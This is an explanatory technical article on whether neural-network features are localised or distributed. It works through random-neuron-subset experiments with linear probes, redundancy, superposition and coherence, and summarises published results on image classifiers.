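# Distributed and localised features in neural network layers: tests with random neuron subsets and linear probes

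## What it means for a feature to sit in few neurons or many

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a series of lists of numbers, one list per layer. A property of the input, such as the presence of a dog, is localised in a layer when one number, or very few, represents it, and distributed when a pattern across many numbers does. Researchers can test which is the case by keeping a random sample of the numbers, discarding the rest and measuring how well a simple classifier still recovers the property. If small random samples regularly do nearly as well as the whole layer, the property cannot sit in only one place. This result doesn't show how the property is spread across the layer, or whether the network itself uses that information.

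### Neurons, representations and linear probes

Each number on a layer's list is the value of one neuron. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the products and, in most designs, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A layer of six neurons produces six numbers for each photograph, and the vector h = (h₁, …, h₆) is the layer's representation of that photograph. Working networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons in a layer. In text embeddings, which condense a passage into a single vector, a neuron is usually called a "dimension".

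A feature here is a property of the input that one can read from the representation, such as "contains a dog" or "is in French". *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) instead uses the word for the raw neuron values, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, uses it for a geometric structure inside the model.

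The standard instrument for reading a feature is the linear probe. For a yes-or-no feature it computes

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆h₆ + b

and answers "yes" when the score is positive. A researcher runs labelled photographs through the network, records h for each one, and fits the weights w and the offset b so that the scores match the labels as well as possible. The network stays frozen throughout: fitting the probe changes nothing in it. With more than two classes the probe computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error at naming the right class fell from 94% after the first block they measured to 31% after the last.

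That fall occurs because the later layers put the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. They don't add information, since no layer can contain more information about a photograph than the layer before it passed on. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could name objects from the activity of the retina, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain the preference for linear probes partly by this problem, since a weighted sum is a reasonable stand-in for what the next stage could extract. The match is only approximate, because most steps between layers in language models are nonlinear.

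### Four arrangements of one feature

Suppose the feature is "contains a dog" and the layer has six neurons whose values can be negative. The table gives the neurons' values for one photograph with a dog and one without, under four codes.

| Code | Dog | No dog | Enough to read "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1, 64, −20, 7, −88, 35 | 0, −12, 51, 90, −3, −76 | Neuron 1 |
| Distributed, every neuron needed | 30, −44, 21, 52, −17, −41 | −25, 38, −33, 14, 47, −41 | All six |
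| Distributed, with copies | 41, 42, 43, 44, 45, 46 | −13, −13, −13, −13, −13, −13 | Any two |
| Concentrated, with weak traces | 10, 9, 4, −2, 6, 1 | 1, 0, −3, 5, 2, −1 | Neuron 1 or neuron 2 |

In the local code, neuron 1 outputs 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise, and the other five neurons respond to unrelated things. A probe with w = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and b = −0.5 classifies every input correctly.

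In the case where every neuron is needed, the six values add up to 1 if the photograph shows a dog and to 0 otherwise. The first five values are random whole numbers between −100 and 100, and the sixth is whatever number gives the correct total. A probe that weights all six equally is always right. If any one neuron is removed and half the photographs show dogs, the best possible guess from the other five is right about 50.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

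In the code with copies, all six neurons share a background level, again a random whole number between −100 and 100, which doesn't depend on whether the photograph shows a dog. A dog adds 1 to the first neuron, 2 to the second, and so on up to 6. One neuron alone gives almost no information about whether there is a dog, because a value of 44 could come from either kind of photograph. Any two neurons are enough to tell, because their values differ exactly when there is a dog.

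In the concentrated code, neurons 1 and 2 rise by about 9 when a dog appears. The other four rise by about 1 on average, but they also vary randomly by several times that amount, so each helps a little in detecting the dog. The degree of concentration here is how much better a small set of well-chosen neurons detects the feature than a random set of the same size.

The two codes labelled "distributed" both spread the feature over a pattern that no single neuron reveals, but one fails with the loss of any neuron and the other survives the loss of any four. The second is redundant, meaning that the same information can be read from more than one part of the layer. The local code would also be redundant if neuron 4 duplicated neuron 1, because the layer would then have two dog neurons, each sufficient by itself. So an experiment in which a layer survives the loss of many neurons is evidence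 of redundancy, but establishing that the code is distributed takes further evidence. Diffuse redundancy is repetition so even that almost any large enough random sample of neurons is sufficient, as in the code with copies.

### Axes other than the neurons

The six values are coordinates, which depend on the choice of axes. A basis is a set of axes for describing the representation. One basis has an axis for each neuron. Rotating those axes gives another basis, in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of neuron values.

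Rotating the axes of neurons 1 and 2 in the code with copies by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₂ − h₁)/√2. The difference coordinate equals 1/√2 for every dog photograph and 0 for every other, so a feature that needed two neurons now sits in a single coordinate. A linear probe on the whole representation does equally well in either basis, because rotating w along with h leaves every score unchanged. A probe restricted to some of the coordinates can do much better in one basis than in the other.

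"Local" and "distributed" therefore describe a feature relative to a basis, and whether the neurons deserve special treatment depends on the part of the network. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish two cases in transformers, the design behind current language models. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. This makes the neuron axes matter to the computation, so they say these layers have a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, has no operation that singles out the neuron axes, so there is less reason to expect a feature to line up with one of them. Features also may not line up with neurons if a layer stores more features than it has neurons, along directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

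Principal components form a basis fitted to data. The first component is the direction along which the representations of a set of inputs vary most. The next is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on until the components span the layer. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of h, and each eigenvalue gives the variance along its component. A component with large variance need not be relevant to the feature of interest. In the code with copies, the first component follows the background level almost exactly. The dog appears in the second, which accounts for roughly 0.02% of the total variance, and the representations do not vary along the remaining four. The feature that any pair of neurons revealed is therefore concentrated in one coordinate of this basis.

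### Present in the neurons, or used from them

A probe's success shows that a weighted sum of the neurons it reads can extract the feature, but it does not show that later layers extract it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this gap to the procedure, because researchers fit the probe after training the network for its own task, and the probe's accuracy does not depend on what later layers do. Belinkov also describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which a probe could learn to predict a linguistic property from a network's representations even though the training data held that property constant, so it could not help with the task. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that the same limit applies to everything probes have recovered from language models, from parse trees to truthfulness.

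The difference is clearest when some neurons are copies of others. Suppose the next layer computes h₂ − h₁ and ignores neurons 3 to 6. If neuron 1 is set to zero, the next layer receives only the value of neuron 2, which is mostly background, so the network can no longer tell dogs from anything else. A new probe trained on neurons 3 to 6 would still classify every input correctly. The layer therefore holds the feature redundantly, as the probe shows, even though the network's use of it is fragile and depends on just two neurons.

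Behaviour can also mislead us about which neurons a network uses. Suppose the next layer adds h₂ − h₁ to h₄ − h₃ and outputs "dog" whenever the total exceeds 0.5. Setting neurons 1 and 2 to zero then changes no answers, even though the network was using both. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that when a researcher removes information and behaviour stays the same, a redundant copy or another pathway may have preserved it.

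### Grandmother cells, distributed representations and random samples

The dispute between local and distributed codes comes from neuroscience. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told students about a fictitious surgeon who cured a man's obsession with his mother by removing every "mother cell" from his brain, and then moved on to "grandmother cells". The term "grandmother cell" stuck, mostly as a joke about theories in which one cell represents one person or thing, though Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed a similar idea in 1967. Lettvin's surgeon had to remove several thousand cells, so the code in his story is both local and highly redundant. In population coding, the rival idea, a pattern of activity over a group of neurons identifies the grandmother, and the same neurons also take part in patterns for other people. In 2005 researchers recording from epilepsy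 patients found cells that responded to one celebrity, including a cell that fired for pictures of Halle Berry and for her name. They took this as evidence of a sparse code, in which few cells respond to any one thing, because nothing showed that the recorded cell was the only one that responded to her or that it responded to nobody else.

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) defined a distributed representation in artificial networks as one in which many units take part in representing each entity and each unit takes part in representing many entities. This definition is still in use. Their main argument for such representations was efficiency. In their example, each of n units switches on when a point falls within its own zone of radius r in a k-dimensional space. Moving the point changes which units are active whenever it crosses the edge of a zone,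 and it crosses more edges when the zones are larger. Accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The advantage disappears when many points fall in the same zones at once.

Hinton and colleagues also removed single units from a small network that mapped 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings. Its middle layer had 20 units, enough for one per word, but after training each unit was involved in many words. The intact network was right 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit missing, it failed 140 times in 10,000 tests. The errors were spread over several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word completely. In 83 of the failures, the network produced the exact meaning of a different word. Because they left the remaining connections unchanged, the experiment tested what the network used.

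An electrode reaches only a few cells, so neuroscientists had to work with samples of neurons. In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) measured how well random samples could identify what a monkey was seeing. They showed two monkeys 77 pictures in eight categories and recorded from more than 300 sites, one after another, in a late stage of the visual system. Most of the analysis used the pooled spikes of several neurons near the electrode. With 256 randomly chosen sites, a linear classifier identified the category correctly 94% of the time, against 12.5% by chance, and the individual picture 72% of the time, against 1.3%. With 100 sites, the figures were 81% and 49%. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of sites, which Hung and colleagues interpreted as a sign of a distributed code rather than a grandmother-like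 one.

The supplement, however, shows that the information was partly concentrated as well as widespread. When Hung and colleagues picked the sites with the clearest responses, they needed far fewer sites for high accuracy. But deleting a substantial share of the sites after training the classifier reduced accuracy only slightly. They added that none of this showed that the brain decodes objects in the same way.

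Researchers began using random sampling on artificial networks partly for convenience. The early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, have a few million values each, and a probe on all of them would take up gigabytes, so Alain and Bengio kept a fixed random subset. Meanwhile, many researchers who wanted to explain networks studied one neuron at a time by looking for the images that activated it most. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested this approach with 560 people, who saw images that strongly activated either a single neuron or a direction across many neurons and had to pick out another image of the same kind. The participants found the directions easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers.

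Anyone who labels single neurons to interpret a model, reads a few to monitor it or deletes some to edit it assumes one of these arrangements. If the assumption is wrong, the feature can remain intact in neurons that nobody checked.

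## What random subsets should show under different kinds of code

A subset curve plots a probe's accuracy against the number of neurons kept. Each kind of code should produce a different curve, and simple formulas give most of these curves. The examples use a layer of n = 2,048 neurons, the width of the last hidden layer in ResNet-50, and most keep a random subset of k = 410 neurons, or 20%. In every case, a new probe is trained on the kept neurons alone. For a yes-or-no feature present in half the inputs, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

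The accuracy curve is simplest for a code that requires every neuron. If a feature depends on the sum of all 2,048 values, like the six-neuron sum described earlier, accuracy stays near 50% until the subset includes every neuron.

### Copies of one neuron

Suppose m neurons each carry the feature perfectly and the others carry nothing about it. A random subset then works if it contains at least one of the m. Any particular neuron lands in the subset with probability k/n, a fact that Ipsen and Wentworth (2012), in *The Effect of Coherence on Sampling from Matrices with Orthonormal Columns*, prove for sampling without replacement. The chance of missing all m copies is about (1 − k/n)^m, so

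P(at least one copy kept) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/n)^m

If a random subset keeps 20% of the neurons, the chance that it includes at least one copy of the feature is 20% when a single neuron carries it, 89% when 10 neurons do and 99% when 20 do. The probe is always right when a copy survives and right half the time when none does, so its average accuracy over many random subsets is about 60%, 95% and 99%.

A random fifth of the layer can almost always be enough to detect a feature even when only 20 neurons, or 1% of the layer, carry a copy of it. Smaller subsets are a harder test. A subset of 41 neurons, or 2%, includes at least one of the 20 copies only a third of the time, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 150 copies. Results from small subsets are therefore better evidence of how widely a feature is spread than results from large ones.

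### Many weak neurons and shared noise

A feature can also be present in every neuron but too faint to be clear in any single one. "Noise" here means the variation among photographs with the same label, such as differences in lighting, background or breed of dog, because a trained network normally produces the same values each time it is given the same photograph. Suppose a dog raises the average value of every neuron by μ, each neuron varies within a class with standard deviation σ, and any two neurons have a correlation of ρ within a class. The neurons are interchangeable, so the best linear probe weights them equally, which amounts to adding up their values.

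The two classes' average sums differ by kμ. The variance of the sum has a part kσ² from the neurons individually and a part k(k − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing the squared difference by the variance gives

d′² = kμ² / (σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ))

where d′ is the distance between the classes in standard deviations. *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* uses the same ratio for pools of neurons in the brain. If the noise is bell-shaped, the best threshold lies halfway between the two averages, and the probe's accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table takes μ/σ = 0.3 and compares a tiny correlation with none.

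| Neurons kept | Accuracy, ρ = 0.01 | Accuracy, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 41 | 79% | 83% |
| 410 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 93% | Almost 100% |

Correlated noise flattens the curve, even when the correlation is too small to notice in any one pair of neurons, because averaging removes only the part of the noise that differs from neuron to neuron. As k grows, the squared signal and the variance of the shared noise both grow as k², so d′² levels off at μ²/(ρσ²). In this example the limit is 9, which gives a maximum accuracy of 93.3%. d′² reaches half of this limit with about 1/ρ = 100 neurons, however many the layer has in total.

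Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues found a curve of this kind in mice (*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, 2021). They recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the visual cortex while the animals watched moving stripes, and measured how much information about the direction of motion a linear decoder could extract from random subsets. Each added neuron contributed less than the one before. When they shuffled the trials to break the correlations between neurons, the information grew linearly with the number of neurons. Their model of the information in N neurons is the formula for d′² rearranged, I = 1/(1/(cN) + 1/I∞), where c is the information per neuron and I∞ is the limit. They estimated that tens of thousands of neurons, a small fraction of those in the area, would hold 95% of the information, although most neurons carried some of it.

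Kafashan and colleagues also found that the percentage of correct answers levelled off whether or not they had shuffled the trials. Accuracy in the right-hand column of the table levels off too, hardly changing between 410 and 2,048 neurons while d′² grows fivefold. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence of redundancy when accuracy is near 100%, so it helps to convert accuracy back into d′ before comparing subsets.

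Shared noise limits accuracy only when it resembles the signal. Suppose instead that dogs raise the activity of half the neurons and lower that of the other half, while the shared noise moves all of them in the same direction. A probe can then cancel the noise by subtracting one half from the other, and 410 random neurons again give about 99.9%. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, proved that under random subsampling, correlated noise can cap the information only if it resembles a change in the stimulus. In recordings of about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in each of five mice, they found too little such noise to cap the information. Information kept growing, in one animal roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, which contradicts the limit that Kafashan and colleagues had inferred from smaller samples.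 Every neuron in an artificial layer can be measured, so there is no need to extrapolate, but a curve that looks flat over part of its range may still be rising slowly.

### Few dimensions without copies

Neurons can be redundant even when no two of them are strongly correlated. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which n − 1 neurons are independent and the last one equals their sum divided by √(n − 1). Every neuron is then an exact weighted sum of the others. Yet with n = 2,048, the last neuron has a correlation of only 0.02 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with one another. This redundancy is small, because removing any one neuron loses no information but removing a second does.

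Random subsets do much better when the layer uses far fewer dimensions than it has neurons. Suppose every representation is a mixture of r fixed patterns, so that h = Uz, where U is a table with n rows and r columns and z holds the r mixing amounts. The k kept neurons give k equations for the r unknowns in z. If r of those equations are independent, we can solve for z and rebuild the whole layer, so any linear probe on the full layer has an exact equivalent on the subset. For r = 10, ten neurons whose rows of U are linearly independent are as good as all 2,048. Accuracy rises until k = r and then stays flat.

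General position can fail, most obviously when one pattern involves only a single neuron. Leverage scores measure this dependence on individual neurons. If the columns of U are orthonormal, as principal components are, the leverage score of neuron i is ‖Uᵢ‖², the squared length of its row. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to r. *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (2014) explains that a score of 1 means the row has a component orthogonal to every other row, so removing it loses a dimension. If all neurons matter equally, each has a score of r/n.

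Coherence turns the largest score into a single number for the layer:

μ_c = (n/r) · max ‖Uᵢ‖²

*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) introduced this version of coherence for the problem of filling in the missing entries of a table. Coherence ranges from 1, when the patterns are spread evenly over the neurons, to n/r, when some pattern is confined to one neuron. In the six-neuron code with copies, r is 2 and the largest leverage score is 0.52, which gives a coherence of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 3.

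About μ_c · r · log r random neurons are enough to recover all r dimensions, up to a constant. Ipsen and Wentworth give a version with the constant filled in. In the notation used here it is

k ≥ 3 · μ_c · r · ln(2r/δ) / ε²

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure and ε, between 0 and 1, controls how much solving for z may amplify small errors. For r = 10, μ_c = 1, a 1% chance of failure and ε = 0.9, the formula gives 282 neurons. Doubling the coherence doubles this to 563, more than the 410 in the running example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer neurons often work.

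The logarithm comes from the problem of collecting a full set of cards by drawing at random. If 100 independent signals are each copied into about 20 neurons, with the copies spread evenly, the coherence μ_c is close to 1. A random subset of 100 neurons covers only about 64 of the 100 signals, because many of its neurons duplicate each other. With 410 neurons, about one signal is still missing on average. If the same 100 dimensions were thoroughly mixed across the neurons, the coherence could also be 1, but any 100 neurons in general position would recover everything. So low coherence does not distinguish evenly copied signals from evenly mixed ones.

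Coherence also has to be interpreted together with the rank. If all 2,048 neurons vary independently, then r = n, every leverage score is 1 and μ_c is 1 again, although no neuron can replace another. For a single feature, it is clearer to measure the coherence of one direction, such as the direction in which the layer's average moves when a dog appears. *High-Rank Matrix Completion and Subspace Clustering with Missing Data* (2011) defines the coherence of a vector x as n times its largest squared entry, divided by the sum of its squared entries. The score is 2,048 for the most concentrated feature, carried by one neuron in 2,048, about 205 for a feature with equal copies in ten neurons, and 1 for the most diffuse feature, spread evenly over the layer.

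Candès and Recht show that randomly oriented subspaces have nearly the lowest possible coherence if they have more than a few dimensions. Ipsen and Wentworth analyse Blendenpik, a program for large regression problems that relies on a similar effect. It applies a random transformation to its data before sampling rows. In neuroscience, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) used the same reasoning to explain why recordings of few neurons can be informative. If activity follows a K-dimensional surface that is randomly oriented relative to the neurons, the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to K and only logarithmically with the size of the circuit.

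### How many dimensions a layer uses

The low-rank account is useful only if r is small in real layers. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They took three image classifiers with 512 or 1,024 neurons in the last hidden layer and used a linear map to predict every neuron in that layer from a random subset. The share of variance explained grew almost in proportion to subset size up to about 6, 20 and 60 neurons in the three networks, and came close to 100% while the subset was still much smaller than the layer.

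A reconstruction could explain nearly all the variance and still miss a low-variance feature, such as the dog in the six-neuron code with copies.

Most published estimates are of a different quantity, the intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of parameters that describes the representations without significant loss. It can be much smaller than r because the representations may lie on a curved surface. Points on a circle need one parameter, the angle, but they span two dimensions, and a curve that winds enough can span hundreds. A linear probe has to work with the spanned dimensions. Doimo and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimensions of 2, 12 and 14 for their three layers, but random subsets needed about 50, 100 and 200 neurons before they behaved like what they call "clones" of the full layer.

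For language models, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions mostly between 5 and 38 in layers of 768 to 4,096 neurons, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds peaks of about 19 to 22 in all six models it examines. A hundred or so random neurons may still not be enough, even though that is roughly the number the sampling formula gives for these dimensions.

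Estimates of intrinsic dimension can't support that step. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, which holds for nearly all common designs. Yet the usual estimates rise in the early layers of most networks. The estimators compare the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours, and they give values that are far too low when the true dimension is high. Their results also depend on the choice of inputs. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, studied a language model in which nouns seemed to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. The sample held more than 2,600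 different nouns and about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples per word, the order reversed. Predicting the missing neurons directly, as Doimo and colleagues did, gives better evidence about random subsets than any of these estimates.

### More features than neurons

A layer can also run out of room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks to find out when superposition occurs. The input x is a list of artificial feature values, each of which is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter representation h = Wx, so each feature has its own direction Wᵢ, the matching column of W. The network then tries to recover the list as

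x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenters assign to each feature.

A network with two neurons stored more of its five features when the features were rarer. When all five were always active, it gave the two most important features directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had neurons.

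The loss of that linear version shows what is at stake:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second grows when their directions overlap, because an active feature then makes others appear slightly active, which is called interference. In the linear version, the benefit of representing an extra feature never outweighs the interference it adds. The ReLU changes this balance by removing negative interference, which leaves no error from it when only one feature is active. A negative offset b can also push small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it. If features are rarely active, they seldom cause interference that the ReLU and offset can't remove. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

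High-dimensional spaces can contain many nearly perpendicular directions. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the number of directions in n dimensions whose overlaps all stay below ε can grow exponentially with ε²n. If each feature's direction across n neurons has entries of +1/√n or −1/√n chosen at random, the overlap between two directions is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√n, or 0.022 for 2,048 neurons. Keeping a random subset of k neurons and rescaling the directions to unit length raises the typical size to 1/√k, or 0.049 for 410 neurons. Choosing the directions carefully would barely reduce these overlaps. A lower bound in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), implies that 10,000 features must have a typical overlap of at least 0.020 on 2,048 neurons and 0.048 on 410.

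If a probe reads one feature along that feature's direction while A other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference has a typical size of √(A/k). With a threshold halfway between absent (0) and present (1), the probe's accuracy is about Φ(½√(k/A)).

| Other active features | 2,048 neurons | 410 neurons | 41 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.9% |
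| 10 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 84% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 84% | 63% |

A random subset of neurons can be large enough to read one feature accurately but too small to read many at once. With ten other features active and 410 neurons kept, a probe for "dog" is wrong on about 0.07% of inputs, an error rate few experiments would detect. But reading all 10,000 features of the same input would produce about seven false alarms, nearly as many as the features actually present. The full layer would produce almost none. A subset curve for one feature, or for a task with a few classes, can therefore make a layer look highly redundant when it has little spare capacity.

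The choice of measure matters as much. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, no linear readout can recover more than n/F of their variance on average, where F is the number of features. For 10,000 features, this limit is 20% with the whole layer and 4% with 410 neurons. The near-perfect accuracies in the table are compatible with these figures because the features are rare. A feature present in one input in a thousand contributes very little variance, but when it appears, its score rises by far more than the usual interference. Cutting the layer to a fifth therefore reduces the limit on recoverable variance fivefold but barely changes the accuracy.

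The survey distinguishes what a layer stores from what a particular decoder can read. For a single linear map that must handle every combination of *a* active features, the number of neurons needed grows nearly as *a*². For methods that search for a small set of active features to explain h, it grows roughly as *a*. If a layer is at its limit, keeping a fifth of the neurons should therefore cut the number of active features that can be read together by a factor of about 2.2 for a linear map and about 5 for the search methods. These are worst-case results for well-designed directions, so they are only a rough guide to trained layers.

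In an extreme case from the same survey, one neuron stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare they are, while a pair of ReLUs explains nearly all of it. A linear probe can therefore have poor accuracy on a subset of neurons that still encodes the feature.

The accuracy formula for superposition is the same as the one for weak neurons with independent noise when μ/σ = 1/√A. A layer with 100 interfering features therefore produces the same average curve as a layer of noisy neurons with μ/σ = 0.1. In a deterministic network, these may be two descriptions of the same situation, because the "noise" in a dog probe's score comes from whatever else is in the photograph.

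All this assumes that each feature's direction involves most of the neurons, which superposition doesn't guarantee. If each direction involves only ten neurons, most random subsets miss most of those ten, and the curve looks more like the one for copies.

### How much random draws should differ

Experimenters usually repeat the random choice of neurons several times and report the spread. For a task with many classes, a small spread does not show that the choice of neurons is unimportant. Suppose a layer represents each of 100 classes with a single neuron. A random 20% of the layer keeps 20% of the classes on average, with a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points. But whether a particular class is kept depends entirely on whether its neuron is in the subset.

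If each class has 20 copies instead, the subset keeps 99% of the classes and the spread shrinks to about 1 point. Accuracy would be high with tiny error bars, even though each class occupies only 1% of the neurons. Following one class across draws shows the difference better than the average does. With one neuron per class, retention of that class is either 0 or 100% in each draw, with a standard deviation of 40 points.

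Averages can also hide one very good neuron among many weak ones. If the weak neurons described above, with ρ = 0.01, are joined by one neuron that is right 99% of the time and has independent noise, the whole layer reaches 99.7% accuracy. A random 410 neurons reach 99.6% if they include the good neuron and 91% if they don't, for an average of 93%. That average looks like the result of a mildly redundant code, even though one neuron nearly matches the whole layer. The accuracies of individual draws fall into two groups, but averaging over many such features would hide the split.

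The table works backwards from the shape of a curve to the codes that could have produced it.

| Average accuracy as random neurons are added | Codes that fit | Can random subsets tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance until almost every neuron is present | A sum that needs every neuron | Only one code listed |
| Rises in proportion to the share kept | One neuron per feature | Only one code listed; each draw keeps or loses a feature entirely |
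| High at 20%, but draws for a single feature fall into two groups | Ten to twenty copies; one strong neuron with weak traces elsewhere | Yes, from single draws: accuracy falls to chance without a copy, but only to the level of the weak neurons without the strong one |
| Still rising at full width | Weak neurons with independent noise; superposition with many active features | **No** |
| Flat well before 20%, with similar results in every draw | Hundreds of copies; weak neurons with shared noise; few dimensions with low coherence; superposition with few active features | **No**, except that very small subsets can expose exact copies |

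## Random subsets read by a newly trained probe

The subset curves of real image classifiers are flat for some tasks and steep for others, even within a single layer. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) measured such curves for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They worked mainly with the penultimate layer, which the network uses to compute its final answer. From each layer they kept a random subset of neurons and trained a new linear probe on a task the network had not been trained on. The four tasks were to recognise ten kinds of object (CIFAR10), 100 kinds of object (CIFAR100), 37 breeds of cat and dog (Oxford-IIIT Pets) and 102 kinds of flower (Flowers). They drew five random subsets of each size.

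Nanda and colleagues judged whether the redundancy was diffuse by looking at the spread between random draws, which was very small. A small spread is weak evidence of diffuse redundancy when the task has many classes, as the earlier example with 100 classes showed.

### How many neurons are enough

Nanda and colleagues summarise each curve with a measure they call DR:

DR = 1 − f/n

Here n is the number of neurons in the layer, and f is the smallest subset size at which the probe keeps, on average, at least a fraction δ of its accuracy on the whole layer. DR is therefore the fraction of neurons that one can discard at random while staying within the tolerance.

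ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons in this layer. With δ = 0.9, its DR is 0.90 on CIFAR10, so f is 10%, or about 205 neurons. On Flowers its DR is 0.20, so f is 80%, or about 1,640 neurons. The table converts the DR values for six networks into numbers of neurons.

| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR10 | Pets | CIFAR100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 115 | 115 | 192 | 192 |
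| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

For CIFAR10 and Pets, between 51 and 205 neurons are enough in every network, although the widest layer has more than ten times as many neurons as the narrowest. A high DR on these tasks therefore mostly reflects a wide layer. Low rank and low coherence would produce this pattern, because the number of neurons needed would then depend on how many dimensions the task uses, not on the layer's width.

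Nanda and colleagues suggest that CIFAR100 and Flowers need more neurons because they have more classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since Pets has 37 and needs no more neurons than CIFAR10, which has ten. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which may be why so few neurons are enough for Pets.

An exact DR would require a probe for every possible subset, so Nanda and colleagues tested only a few sizes, which makes these figures coarse. Each of the 24 values behind the table is one of six numbers, from 0.20 to 0.95. ResNet50's 0.20 on Flowers means that 80% of the neurons were enough and that the next smaller size tested, apparently 50%, was not.

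A tolerance of 0.9 is also lenient. If the whole layer is right 90% of the time, a subset needs only 81% accuracy to pass, which means nearly twice as many errors. For a yes-or-no feature, that fall in accuracy means losing about 53% of d′², the squared distance between the classes. ResNet50 meets a stricter standard on CIFAR10, where a random 20% of its neurons comes within 5% of the full layer's accuracy.

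Even the CIFAR10 result could occur if only a small share of the layer's neurons held each feature. If 29 of ResNet50's neurons (1.4% of the layer) held exact copies of a feature, about 95% of random subsets of 205 neurons would include at least one of them.

### Comparing a subset with its own layer

Nanda and colleagues also compared representations directly, without a task, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The method asks whether two representations agree about which inputs are alike. Take N images and subtract each neuron's average over them. For the first representation, build an N × N table K that holds the dot product of the vectors for every pair of images, and build a table L in the same way for the second. Then

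CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Comparing a subset with its whole layer partly compares the subset with itself. A dot product is a sum over neurons, so the whole layer's table of dot products equals the subset's table plus the table for the discarded neurons. Suppose that all neurons vary independently and by the same amount, and that there are many more images than neurons. The CKA between a random fraction p of the neurons and the whole layer is then √p, or 0.32 for a tenth of the neurons, even though no neuron's activation helps predict another's.

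In a ResNet50 trained to resist deliberately altered images, a random tenth of the neurons had a CKA above 0.9 with the whole layer, far higher than independent neurons would give. Nanda and colleagues also compared pairs of random subsets. Two subsets that each hold a fraction p of the neurons share about that fraction of their members, so independent neurons would give a CKA of about p. The measured CKA was about 0.8 for subsets of 10% in the same network and of 20% in an ordinary ResNet50.

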